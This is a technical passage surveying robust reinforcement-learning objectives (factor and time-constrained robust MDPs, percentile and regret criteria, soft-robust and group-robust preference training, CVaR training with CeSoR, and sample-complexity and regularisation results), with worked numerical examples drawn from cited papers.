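| What the wind can do | Exposed route, average | Exposed route, worst case | Sheltered route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one direction throughout | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Reverse between segments | 14 | 8 | 12 |

In the lower row, giving up 2 points of average return raises the worst-case return by 4. A robust planner that assumes reversals behaves the same way in both rows, so the designer can't tell from its behaviour whether the loss was necessary. To find out, the designer has to evaluate both routes again under the changes that can really happen.

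### Linking transitions through common factors

Errors in different states often have a common cause. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément give the example of a patient whose genetics affect how an illness progresses at every stage. Their model builds all transition distributions out of r factors, w₁ to w_r, each of which is itself a distribution over next states:

P(s, a, ·) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ.

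The weights uᵢ(s, a) are non-negative, sum to 1 and are fixed and known, while the factors are uncertain. The objective is still the worst-case return. Any uncertainty set can take this form if r is as large as the number of state-action pairs, so the form alone doesn't make the problem easier. Goyal and Grand-Clément also assume that the adversary chooses each factor independently, which they call r-rectangularity. Under this assumption, they obtain a deterministic optimal policy and an efficient algorithm. According to *Robust Markov Decision Process*, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to r and to the cube of the number of states.

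The factor model works because a single choice of factors is worst for every state at once. For any value function v, the expected value after action a in state s is Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a)(wᵢ · v). Since no weight uᵢ(s, a) is negative, choosing each wᵢ to minimise wᵢ · v gives the lowest expected value in every state. A policy's worst-case return would therefore be the same if the adversary could choose different factors for each state-action pair. This also means that a factor model can't capture the wind example, where the worst wind direction for one segment is the best for the other. Any r-rectangular set that includes both wind directions still values the exposed route at 8 or less.

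A factor model can still help by shrinking the set of possible transitions in each state, because it excludes distributions that no combination of the factors produces. On two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clément report that their policy had higher worst-case and nominal returns than the policy for an s-rectangular set. These gains are relative to another robust method, not to ordinary training. The method relies on weights that the designer estimates from the nominal transitions by non-negative matrix factorisation. If the weights are wrong, the true environment may lie outside the set.

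Grand-Clément's notes also cover "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states may depart from the nominal model. If both segments of the exposed route nominally earn 10 and at most one may drop to 4, the guaranteed return is 14. However, the designer has to know the limit, and a limit that is too low excludes real environments.

### Limiting how fast the environment can change

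Zouitine and colleagues describe every environment by a parameter vector ψ, such as the mass and rod length of a pendulum. A single ψ determines the transitions in all states, so the transitions can't vary independently. But they point out that the main robust deep learning algorithms let the adversary pick a new ψ at every step. Because an agent visits only one state at a time, the adversary can give the pendulum a heavy mass in one position and a light one in the next.

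Their time-constrained robust MDP keeps the worst-case objective but limits how far ψ can move in one step, requiring ‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L. In the wind example, suppose the wind w lies between −1 and 1 and the exposed route's two segments earn 7 + 3w₁ and 7 − 3w₂. The route then returns 14 + 3(w₁ − w₂), so its worst-case return is 14 − 3L, which is 14 if the wind can't change (L = 0) and 8 if it can reverse completely (L = 2). The exposed route is the better choice when L is below 2/3, or one third of the wind's full range.

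To solve the problem, Zouitine and colleagues add ψ to the state and let the adversary choose only the change in ψ. Repeated updates then converge, as in the rectangular case, and the best policy depends on both the state and ψ. This guarantee holds only if the agent can observe ψ. They also propose a version in which the agent sees the previous state and action as a clue to ψ, and another in which it sees only the current state. If the agent can't observe ψ, an optimal policy based on the current state alone may not exist, and the updates may not converge.

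The bound L is another guess. If it is too small, the policy is unprepared for a sudden change such as a broken joint. A small L also does little to reduce pessimism in long episodes, because a parameter that moves by a thousandth of its range per step can still cross the whole range in 1,000 steps.

### Using probabilities to decide how much to guard against

The percentile criterion, the quantile objective mentioned earlier, allows a guarantee to fail occasionally. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state it as the choice of a policy π and a number y:

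maximise y, subject to P[ J(π, e) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability comes from a Bayesian posterior over transition models. δ = 0 gives the worst case, δ = 0.5 would give the median, and a typical choice is 0.05. The exact problem is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues approximate it with an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. The robust return is then a valid guarantee, but it is often low because the set must contain the whole true model, even though the criterion concerns only the return.

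They show that the shortfall depends not on the set's volume but on its span, the largest difference in expected value between two distributions in the set. The robust guarantee falls below the best percentile guarantee by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span. In one of their examples, a single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), with mean probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the required confidence is 80%.

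Most of the uncertainty there is about how probability is split between the two states with equal rewards, which doesn't affect the return. The posterior mean return is 0.19. A symmetric set with 80% probability has to be wide enough to cover the uncertain split, so it also lets the adversary add about 0.15 to the probability of the bad state, and the guaranteed return falls to about 0. A set that only caps the probability of the bad state at 0.077 also has 80% probability, but it guarantees a return of 0.15. Behzadian and colleagues get closer to this shape by giving more weight to errors that matter for the value function.

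With only one action available, a better guarantee changes no decision, so the average stays at 0.19. If a safe action worth 0.1 is also available, a planner using the symmetric set chooses the safe action and loses 0.09 on average, while a planner using the better-shaped set keeps the original action.

The improvement depends on a good prior and on knowing which states have extreme values. The approximation is also still rectangular, so it can't remove the error in the wind example. Like any quantile, the criterion doesn't measure how low returns fall when the guarantee fails.

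Xu and Mannor have the designer supply a sequence of nested sets, each with a probability of containing the true parameters. The policy maximises its expected return under the worst distribution consistent with these probabilities. Suppose an action returns at least 9 throughout an inner set, which has a 90% probability of containing the true parameters, and at least 1 throughout an outer set, which is certain to contain them. The worst distribution puts 90% of the probability at the worst point of the inner set and 10% at the worst point of the outer set, so the action's expected return is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. A planner that used only the outer set would value the action at 1 and prefer a safe return of 7, while one that used only the inner set would value it at 9 and ignore the 10% probability that the parameters lie outside that set.

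A single transition illustrates the reduction to a robust MDP mentioned earlier. Every mixture 0.9p + 0.1q, with p from the inner set and q from the outer one, is a transition distribution, and these mixtures form a single uncertainty set. Xu and Mannor show that the full problem can be solved in polynomial time under mild conditions.

The stated probabilities still have to be right. Requiring the sets to be nested is also restrictive, since evidence may support several separate groups of models. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) also allows disjoint sets, but if two sets overlap, one must still contain the other for the problem to stay tractable. The paper defines these sets separately for each state, so its method too can combine bad outcomes that never occur together.

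### Measuring regret against an existing policy

A company that already has a working policy may care less about the lowest possible return than about doing worse than it does now. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore maximise the smallest improvement over a baseline policy π_B:

max over π of [ min over e in U of ( J(π, e) − J(π_B, e) ) ].

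If this optimum is ζ, the new policy returns at least ζ more than the baseline in every environment in U. Its worst-case return and its average return under any distribution over U are therefore also at least ζ higher, so both improve if ζ is positive. The optimum is never negative, because the baseline itself scores 0.

The usual safety test compares the new policy's lowest return with the baseline's highest return, though the two may come from different environments. Suppose both policies finish with the same uncertain segment, worth between 4 and 10, and the new policy earns 1 extra point before it. The new policy fails the test because its minimum of 5 is below the baseline's maximum of 10, although it is better by 1 in every environment. Petrik and colleagues point out that with enough uncertainty even the baseline fails this test against itself. Subtracting the baseline's return from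 the new policy's return within each environment removes the uncertainty they share. A method that does this can improve the parts of a policy where the model is accurate and leave the rest unchanged.

The best policy may have to randomise. In one of their examples, an action improves on the baseline by 1 in one model and by 0 in the other, and a second action does the reverse. Always taking the same action gives a worst-case improvement of 0, while choosing between the two with equal probability gives an expected improvement of ½ in either model.

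The main drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, because the same environment must determine both policies' returns. If the designer knows the baseline's transitions exactly, J(π_B, e) is a constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Otherwise, Petrik and colleagues use an approximate algorithm, which outperformed the standard approach in their experiments when the model was uncertain. The objective can also be too cautious, because doing slightly worse than the baseline in one environment is enough to rule out a new policy, however much it gains in the others.

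### Measuring regret against the best possible return

In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm generates the environments, or levels, in which an agent trains. If that algorithm tries to minimise the agent's return, it can produce impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that uses regret instead. Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the agent's return, and the aim is to minimise the largest regret. In an impossible level, the best achievable return is as low as the agent's own, so regret is zero and the generator is not rewarded for producing the level.

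The best policy can differ between the two objectives even when every level is possible. Suppose X and Y are the only policies and the two levels are equally likely.

| Policy | Hard level | Easy level | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 6 |

Maximising the worst return selects Y, which gains 1 point on the hard level but loses 2.5 points of average return. Minimising the largest regret selects X. In general, though, it does not guarantee a high average, because the largest regret, like the worst return, does not depend on how likely each level is. Nor does it ensure a return of 3 on every level for a designer who needs that. Minimising regret also requires an estimate of the best achievable return. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns, so the accuracy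 of its estimate depends on how close the second agent comes to the best achievable return.

Even a policy that achieves minimax regret can miss easy improvements, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. For example, some levels might have a prize of 10 behind one of two unmarked doors, with time to open only one. No policy can find the prize more than half the time on average across the two versions, so the largest regret can't fall below 5. The agent might also have a regret of 4 in some mazes, which practice could reduce to 0. The generator would keep choosing the door levels because their regret is higher, so the agent would never practise the mazes.

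Beukman and colleagues refine the objective so that the agent keeps improving in the remaining levels without losing its bound on the largest regret. The resulting policies are a subset of the minimax-regret policies. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in experiments where training against an ordinary minimax-regret adversary stagnated. It removes a loss similar to the avoidable one in Grand-Clément's prize problem.

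### Combining average and worst-case return

Worst-case objectives are useful when a designer has no reliable probabilities, but ignoring probabilities can sacrifice a lot of reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a problem with two levers (arms). One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. One agent assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the worst-case agent used no such probability and prepared for the less favourable world.

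The table gives each agent's median regret relative to a policy that knows the true world. The average-return agent here always takes the action with the highest expected return.

| Share of risky worlds | Average-return agent's assumed share | Its median regret | Worst-case agent's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

When the assumed probabilities were accurate, the average-return agent matched the worst-case agent in mostly risky worlds and did far better in mostly safe ones. The worst-case agent did better only when those probabilities were badly wrong. Its median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds equals 99 pulls of the worse arm, at a regret of 0.4 each.

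A pull of the trapped arm adds about 9.6 to expected regret in a risky world, while avoiding that arm adds 0.4 in a safe one. These results imply that, for an agent that knows which arm gives more reward and has to commit to one, avoiding the better arm raises average return only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. If only 1% are risky, the worst-case agent is too cautious to maximize average return, though its worst case is still better.

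Soft-robust objectives are a compromise between the two. Some average the return over the models in the uncertainty set, which removes the adversary altogether. Others maximise a weighted sum such as

(1 − χ) × average return + χ × worst-case return,

with χ between 0 and 1. This resembles the weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return that traces the exact frontier when only rewards are uncertain, except that an average over environments replaces nominal return.

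A weight χ that works in one task can be far too cautious in another. In the ten-environment example from earlier, policy A has an average of 90 and a worst case of 0, while B returns 80 everywhere, so B is better once χ exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. In the two-armed problem with 1% of worlds risky, a χ of just over 3% makes the agent avoid the better arm, because the possible loss is so large. Making that loss ten times larger would lower the threshold further, even if it were no more likely. This dependence on the task is also why researchers tune such weights by experiment when they train against corrupted observations.

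Language models can face the same problem when different groups of people want different answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses records of people choosing between two responses. Ordinary preference training lowers the average loss on these records, where the loss is lower when the model favours the chosen response more strongly. A large group can dominate this average, so Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead. The method is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method with the same abbreviation.

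Each training step draws an example, raises the weight of its group in line with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1 and then updates the model using the new weight. An adjustment for group size prevents small groups from being neglected. Ramesh and colleagues also propose a softer objective,

(1 − χ) Σ μ_g L_g + χ max L_g,

where L_g is the loss of group g and μ_g is its fixed share of the average. The adversary then controls only a fraction χ of the total weight. With five equally weighted groups and χ = 0.5, every group keeps a weight of at least 10%, and none can exceed 60%.

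Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, their method gave the worst-off country a lower loss and higher accuracy than the same training without group weights, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. It raised the weights of the two countries that started with the lowest accuracy and lowered the other three. This comparison used the pure worst-group objective, so it doesn't show which value of χ would best preserve average performance, and they leave that choice to future work.

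One of Ramesh and colleagues' proofs suggests that the conflict between average and worst-group performance need not be fundamental. The prompt includes the person's group, so the model can answer each group differently. If nothing restricts the policy, the reward-maximisation problem behind the method has the same solution whether the objective is average or worst-group performance. A real model uses the same parameters for all groups and learns from limited data, so improving performance for one group may still reduce it for another. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the pure worst-group objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also say it offers no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult to learn.

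## How do limited data and imperfect training change the trade-off?

Most of the comparisons so far have involved optimal policies. Training usually stops short of these. Let π̂_A be the policy that ordinary training actually finds, and π̂_W the one that robust training finds. Their difference in average return is

A(π̂_A) − A(π̂_W) = [A(π_A) − A(π_W)] + [A(π_W) − A(π̂_W)] − [A(π_A) − A(π̂_A)].

The measured loss in average return is therefore the true conflict between the objectives, plus the amount by which robust training falls short of π_W's average return, minus the amount by which ordinary training falls short of π_A's. Robust objectives are often harder to train, and the measured loss then overstates the conflict. But if ordinary training falls far enough short, the measured loss is negative and robust training raises the average.

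### Learning from the worst episodes

Risk-averse reinforcement learning often maximises the mean return of the worst share b of episodes within one environment. Policy gradient methods run a batch of episodes, then adjust the policy's parameters θ so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely. To do the same for the tail, it helps to write the tail mean as a maximisation over a threshold q, where R is the return of an episode:

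mean of the worst share b = max over q of { q − (1/b) E[max(q − R, 0)] }.

The best q is the quantile where the tail begins. For Policy A from the ten-environment example, with b = 0.2 and q = 100, only the failing environment falls below q. It does so by 100 points with probability 0.1, so the result is 100 − 5 × 10 = 50, as before.

Since q already maximises the expression, a small change in q has no first-order effect. The gradient only has to capture how θ changes the probability of each episode. That probability is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which don't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out:

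gradient = (1/b) E[ 1{R ≤ q} (R − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The factor 1{R ≤ q} is 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for all others. When the target is the worst 5%, 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 therefore contribute directly to the update, and the other 950 only help to estimate q. If episodes are about equally noisy, an average over 50 has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as an average over 1,000.

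The factor R − q is also never positive, so each update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never uses a successful episode to make its actions more likely.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can stop learning altogether. Suppose a share β of a policy's episodes end with the same lowest return, and β is larger than b. Every episode in the tail then has R = q, so R − q is 0 and the gradient vanishes. The policy doesn't change, so the next batch is much like the last. They call this "blindness to success", because the optimiser never uses the better episodes, even when they are common in the batch.

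Training can escape only if a batch happens to contain unusually few of the lowest-return episodes. For batches of N episodes, the probability of this happening at any point in n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − b)²).

With b = 5%, β = 25%, N = 400 and a million updates, the bound is below one in ten million. It is informative only when β is well above b. At β = 10% and the same batch size, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

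Their Guarded Maze shows the problem. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose to the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher mean. But the worst 5% of crossings are roughly the worst quarter of encounters with the guard, in which the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path is better in the tail.

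A standard tail-gradient method, GCVaR, quickly learned to avoid the guard. At one stage of training, the agent took the long path in up to half of a batch's episodes, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and all of them returned exactly −32. GCVaR ended with a policy that stays away from both the guard and the target.

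### Separating hard conditions from bad actions

An episode can go badly because the conditions were hard or because the policy acted poorly. Greenberg and colleagues wanted to train on hard conditions while still learning from good actions. Their method, CeSoR, changes GCVaR in two ways.

CeSoR starts by training on all episodes and tightens the tail gradually. If training lasts M updates, the share of episodes in use at update m is

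max(b, 1 − (1 − b) m / (0.8M)).

In the maze, M is 250 and b is 5%, so the optimiser uses the worst 52.5% of returns at update 100 and reaches the worst 5% at update 200. Successful episodes can therefore influence the policy early in training.

CeSoR also learns which conditions produce low returns and samples them more often. In the maze, it controls the guard's frequency and average toll. After each batch, it moves these settings towards those of the worst episodes, but it still draws 20% of each batch from the original distribution in case the difficult conditions change as the policy improves. To correct for the oversampling, it weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their sampling probability. Greenberg and colleagues limited these weights to between 1/5 and 5, which keeps them stable but introduces some bias.

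The table compares the policies on test episodes. It includes distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of just the mean.

| Method | Mean return | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Ordinary distributional method | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional method trained on the tail | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

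Compared with ordinary training, GCVaR lost 36 points of mean return and gained 31 points in the tail, while CeSoR lost 2 and gained 56. The conflict between the two paths accounts for only about 2 of GCVaR's 36 lost points, and the other 34 came from GCVaR's training. Someone who compared only GCVaR with ordinary training would conclude that protection in this maze requires a large loss of mean return.

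Neither change was enough alone. With only the gradual tightening, the agent learned to take the short path and had stopped trying the long one by the time the target was strict enough to discourage the short one. With only the oversampling, training still ignored successful episodes, as it did with GCVaR. Starting from an ordinarily trained policy didn't help either, because that policy already favoured the short path.

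In a second experiment, the agent allocated servers to incoming requests, which surged about once in every 72 one-hour episodes. The GCVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times. The CeSoR agent usually ran five and added more during a surge, while the agent from ordinary training usually ran four. CeSoR's average cost was 7% above that of ordinary training and 33% below GCVaR's, so GCVaR's was about 60% above that of ordinary training. CeSoR also had the lowest cost in the worst 1% of episodes, 44% below ordinary training and 17% below GCVaR.

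The third experiment was a driving task in which the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The target was again the worst 1% of episodes, so GCVaR learned from only four episodes in each batch of 400. Although GCVaR is meant to improve performance in this tail, it did worse there than ordinary training. CeSoR reduced the tail cost by 28% compared with both methods.

CeSoR needs a simulator or some other way to control the training conditions. The uncertainty reported for these comparisons covers variation between episodes rather than between independent training runs, so it doesn't measure how reliably each method finds these policies. Meta-learners choose among tasks instead of episodes, and concentrating on the hardest tasks can narrow their training data in a similar way.

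### When an agent and an adversary learn together

Some robust methods train a second learner, an adversary, to make the environment harder. Even a tiny example of this can be unstable. A prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors. The agent opens door 1 with probability ½ + x, and the adversary puts the prize there with probability ½ + y. The agent's expected return is

½ + 2xy.

At x = y = 0 the agent is guaranteed ½, and neither side can gain by changing. Suppose both sides start near this point and follow their own gradients simultaneously with step size η. Then x becomes x + 2ηy and y becomes y − 2ηx, so each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 4η². With η = 0.05, the distance from this point grows by about 0.5% per step, so it goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 790 steps. By then the agent swings between nearly always opening door 1 and nearly always opening door 2.

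If training stops at one of those extremes, the agent's worst-case return is close to 0. Its average over equally likely doors is still ½, because every policy averages ½ in this problem. The instability therefore lowers the worst-case return without raising the average. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it. Averaging the agent's policies over a full swing gives a policy much closer to choosing each door with probability ½.

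Robust dynamic programming avoids these swings because it solves the adversary's problem exactly before each update, and each update shrinks the error by a factor of γ. It requires a tractable uncertainty set and enough data to estimate the nominal transitions.

### The statistical price of robustness

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how many samples a planner needs from a simulator of the nominal environment to achieve a worst-case return within ε of the best possible. The planner tries every action in every state N times, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, places an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set around the estimate and computes the robust policy.

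For an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best nominal return grows as

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier guarantees for robust planning were worse. Panaganti and Kalathil had bounds that grew with S² and (1 − γ)⁻⁴, and they left open whether the extra factors were a real cost of robustness or a product of the proof.

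The answer depends on how the designer measures distance between transition distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so a radius of σ lets the adversary move up to σ of the probability to the worst state. Shi and colleagues proved that the robust planner then needs

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²)

samples, and that no method can do substantially better. This is never more than ordinary planning needs. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times fewer.

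A short calculation shows why. Let V_max and V_min be the robust values of the best and worst states. The adversary can always send the agent to the worst state with probability σ, so

V_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)V_max + σV_min].

Because no value is negative, V_max − V_min is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). In the same example, the values of two states can differ by at most about 9 with the adversary, compared with as much as 100 without it. Smaller differences in value between states are easier to estimate accurately.

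But this also makes the objective give less weight to where the agent ends up, roughly as if the discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.99. If real transitions never deviate that far, the planner needs less data only because it is solving a more short-sighted problem. The theorem's accuracy guarantee is for worst-case return, so it doesn't show how much average return the policy gives up.

The chi-square divergence leads to the opposite result. It divides each squared difference by the nominal probability, so it penalises changes to rare outcomes more heavily. If a bad outcome has nominal probability p, the adversary can raise it to

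p + √(σp(1 − p)).

With p = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the worst-case probability is about 0.01, a hundredfold increase. A planner that takes 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of never observing the outcome. It would then estimate the probability as 0, and a chi-square set around that estimate doesn't let the adversary give the outcome any probability. The planner would ignore a danger whose worst-case probability is 1%. A total variation set is less sensitive to this error because it lets the adversary move probability to a state that never appeared in the data.

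Shi and colleagues proved that when the uncertainty set's size, σ, is around 1, chi-square robustness requires 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary planning, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. For very large sets, the number of samples required grows in proportion to σ. Between these cases, their upper and lower bounds differ by powers of 1/(1 − γ), so the exact number is unknown.

Panaganti and Kalathil also considered sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the altered and nominal probabilities. Their guarantee for these sets grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and the exponential factor alone exceeds 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. But this is an upper limit for one algorithm, and the total variation result shows how much a better analysis can reduce such a limit.

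### Robustness as a penalty

Training against an adversary can sometimes be replaced by ordinary training with a penalty. Regularisation, which adds a penalty to discourage a model from fitting chance patterns in limited data, often improves results on new data. If robust training is a form of regularisation, it might improve average performance for the same reason.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, established an exact correspondence. Suppose the reward errors in state s form a vector, with one entry per action, whose length is at most α. The policy's expected reward changes by the sum of these errors weighted by the action probabilities π_s. The worst vector of length α points directly against π_s and lowers the expected reward by

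α‖π_s‖,

where ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The robust return is therefore the nominal return with this penalty deducted at every visit to s. An agent that always takes the same action has ‖π_s‖ = 1, while one that splits evenly between two actions has ‖π_s‖ ≈ 0.71. If the actions have nominal rewards of 1 and 0.8, and α = 1, always taking the better action guarantees 0, while tossing a coin guarantees about 0.19. The coin also lowers nominal reward from 1 to 0.9.

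Mixing helps here because the uncertainty set limits the combined size of the errors. If each reward can instead be wrong by its own fixed amount, as in Xu and Mannor's machine-replacement problem, the adversary lowers every reward by its full amount, and mixing offers no protection.

Uncertain transitions add a second penalty. If the errors in the transition table for state s have a combined length of at most β, the deduction is

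γβ‖v‖‖π_s‖,

where v lists the values of all possible next states. An error in predicting the next state costs more when a lot of future reward is at stake. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of the work, restates the equivalence and presents it as a route to cheaper robust learning.

This formula can be more pessimistic than the real uncertainty warrants because it allows transition probabilities that don't sum to 1. If every next state is worth 10, no valid change in these probabilities can affect the return, but ‖v‖ is positive, so the penalty is too. Shi and colleagues' chi-square adversary avoids this problem because its effect resembles subtracting √σ times the standard deviation of the next state's value, which is 0 when all next states are worth the same.

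The formula also applies only to a narrow range of β. To guarantee that repeated updates converge, Derman and colleagues require β to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), which is about 0.002 for γ = 0.99 and S = 25 states.

Their experiment on a 5 × 5 grid measured computing time. Evaluating a fixed policy took 54.8 seconds when the program solved the adversary's problem at each update, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 0.008 seconds without robustness. The first two methods gave the same values, as the theorem predicts. When computing time is limited, using the penalty could allow much more training. But the experiment did not compare the returns of trained policies, so it is not evidence that the penalty raises average performance.

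### Rewarding randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning was not designed around an uncertainty set, but it has a similar interpretation. It adds the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), to the reward at each step. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. It can also be written as the result of a minimisation:

H(π) = min over Δ of [ log Σ exp Δ(a) − Σ π(a)Δ(a) ].

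An adversary subtracts Δ(a) from the reward for action a, but incurs a penalty of log Σ exp Δ(a). Its best choice is Δ(a) = log π(a), which subtracts more from the rewards of the actions the policy uses most. The policy can limit the damage by spreading probability over several actions.

Derman and colleagues show that the uncertainty set behind this interpretation contains, for each action a, every reward that exceeds the nominal reward by at least log(1/π(a)). The set changes whenever the policy changes, and it excludes the nominal reward unless the policy always takes that action. A designer would be unlikely to choose such a set to represent her uncertainty about the rewards.

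*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves the converse result that, for any collection of possible reward functions, maximum-entropy training on some single reward function produces a robust policy. The proof uses log π*(a | s) as the reward, where π* is the robust policy. As the paper acknowledges, finding this reward still requires solving the robust problem.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), by Eysenbach and Levine, extends the argument to uncertain transitions. Let p be the nominal transition probabilities and p̃ the altered ones, and suppose that all rewards are positive. Over T steps, the logarithm's concavity gives

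log E_p̃[Σ rₜ] ≥ log T + E_p[ Σ ( (1/T) log rₜ + log(p̃ₜ/pₜ) ) ].

The adversary can change only the term log(p̃ₜ/pₜ). If a budget ε limits the expected sum over time of log Σ (p/p̃), where the inner sum runs over actions and next states, then, again by the minimisation formula for entropy, the adversary's term adds up to at least the total entropy of actions and next states, minus ε. Training that maximises this entropy together with the logarithm of the reward therefore raises a lower bound on the worst-case return.

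Raising the lower bound on worst-case return need not raise the worst-case return itself, because the gap between them can change. Unlike the usual objective, this one takes the logarithm of the reward and includes the entropy of next states. Derman and colleagues consider the connection to uncertain transitions weak. They point out that it covers only particular uncertainty sets and treats reward and transition errors separately, so it doesn't guarantee protection when both occur.

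### Guarding against the policy's own mistakes

Action-robust training gives the adversary control over the agent's actions with some probability ρ. When the agent chooses action a and the adversary would choose b, the next state follows

(1 − ρ)P(s, a, ·) + ρP(s, b, ·).

The adversary can only cause transitions that some available action could have caused, so it cannot invent impossible ones.

Training against an adversary that sometimes takes control can raise ordinary return if the learned policy makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a path along a cliff takes 10 steps and a path further inland takes 12. Each step loses 1 point, and a fall loses 100 and ends the episode. One wrong step causes a fall on the cliff path, but a fall on the inland path takes two in a row. A policy that makes no mistakes should take the cliff path and lose 10 points. If the trained policy takes a wrong step 1%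 of the time, it loses about 19 points on average on the cliff path and only slightly more than 12 on the inland path. An adversarially trained policy would prefer the inland path and so do better even with no adversary present. Once further training brings the error rate below about 0.2%, the cliff path loses fewer points on average, and preferring the inland path lowers ordinary return.

### Guarding against the planner's approximations

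A planner can also make systematic errors because its model is too simple. State aggregation, for example, treats each group of states as a single state. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian used robustness to control the resulting errors. The true environment is fixed in their setting, and they measure success by ordinary expected return.

Suppose a planner groups two states, L and M, and has to take the same action in both. Action 1 earns 0 in L and 1 in M, and always leads to L. Action 2 earns 0.1 in either state and leaves the state unchanged. An ordinary planner that gives L and M equal weight values action 1 at 0.5 per step, or 50 in total at γ = 0.99. But always taking action 1 earns at most 1, because the agent reaches L immediately and stays there. The planner overestimates action 1 because equal weights don't account for how the action changes the time spent in each state.

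Petrik and Subramanian let an adversary choose the weights within each group. The adversary puts all the weight on L, which reduces the value of action 1 to 0, so the planner chooses action 2 and earns 10. Robustness raises the average return here even though the environment has no uncertainty.

Their theorem compares the chosen policy π̃ with π*, the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group. Let ρ(π) be a policy's true expected return and ρ⁻(π) its return under the adversary's weights, which is never higher. Because the robust planner chooses π̃ to maximise ρ⁻,

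ρ(π*) − ρ(π̃) ≤ ρ(π*) − ρ⁻(π̃) ≤ ρ(π*) − ρ⁻(π*).

The loss therefore depends only on how badly the planner underestimates the good policy π*. An ordinary planner can also overestimate a bad policy and choose it for that reason. If ε is the smallest error with which one value per group can represent the optimal value function, the guarantees are:

| Planner | Largest possible loss | At γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 |
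|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aggregation | 4γε/(1 − γ)² | 396 |
| Robust aggregation | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can return more than 100, so the ordinary guarantee, which limits the loss to 396, is uninformative. The robust guarantee limits the loss to 2. Both are bounds for the worst case over possible problems, and ordinary aggregation will often do much better than its bound. Petrik and Subramanian also report experiments in which the robust version found significantly better policies with little extra computation.

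### Do the gains shrink as data and models improve?

If robust training helps by limiting errors, its benefit should disappear when the errors do. Both aggregation bounds behave this way, since they are proportional to ε and are therefore 0 when ε is 0.

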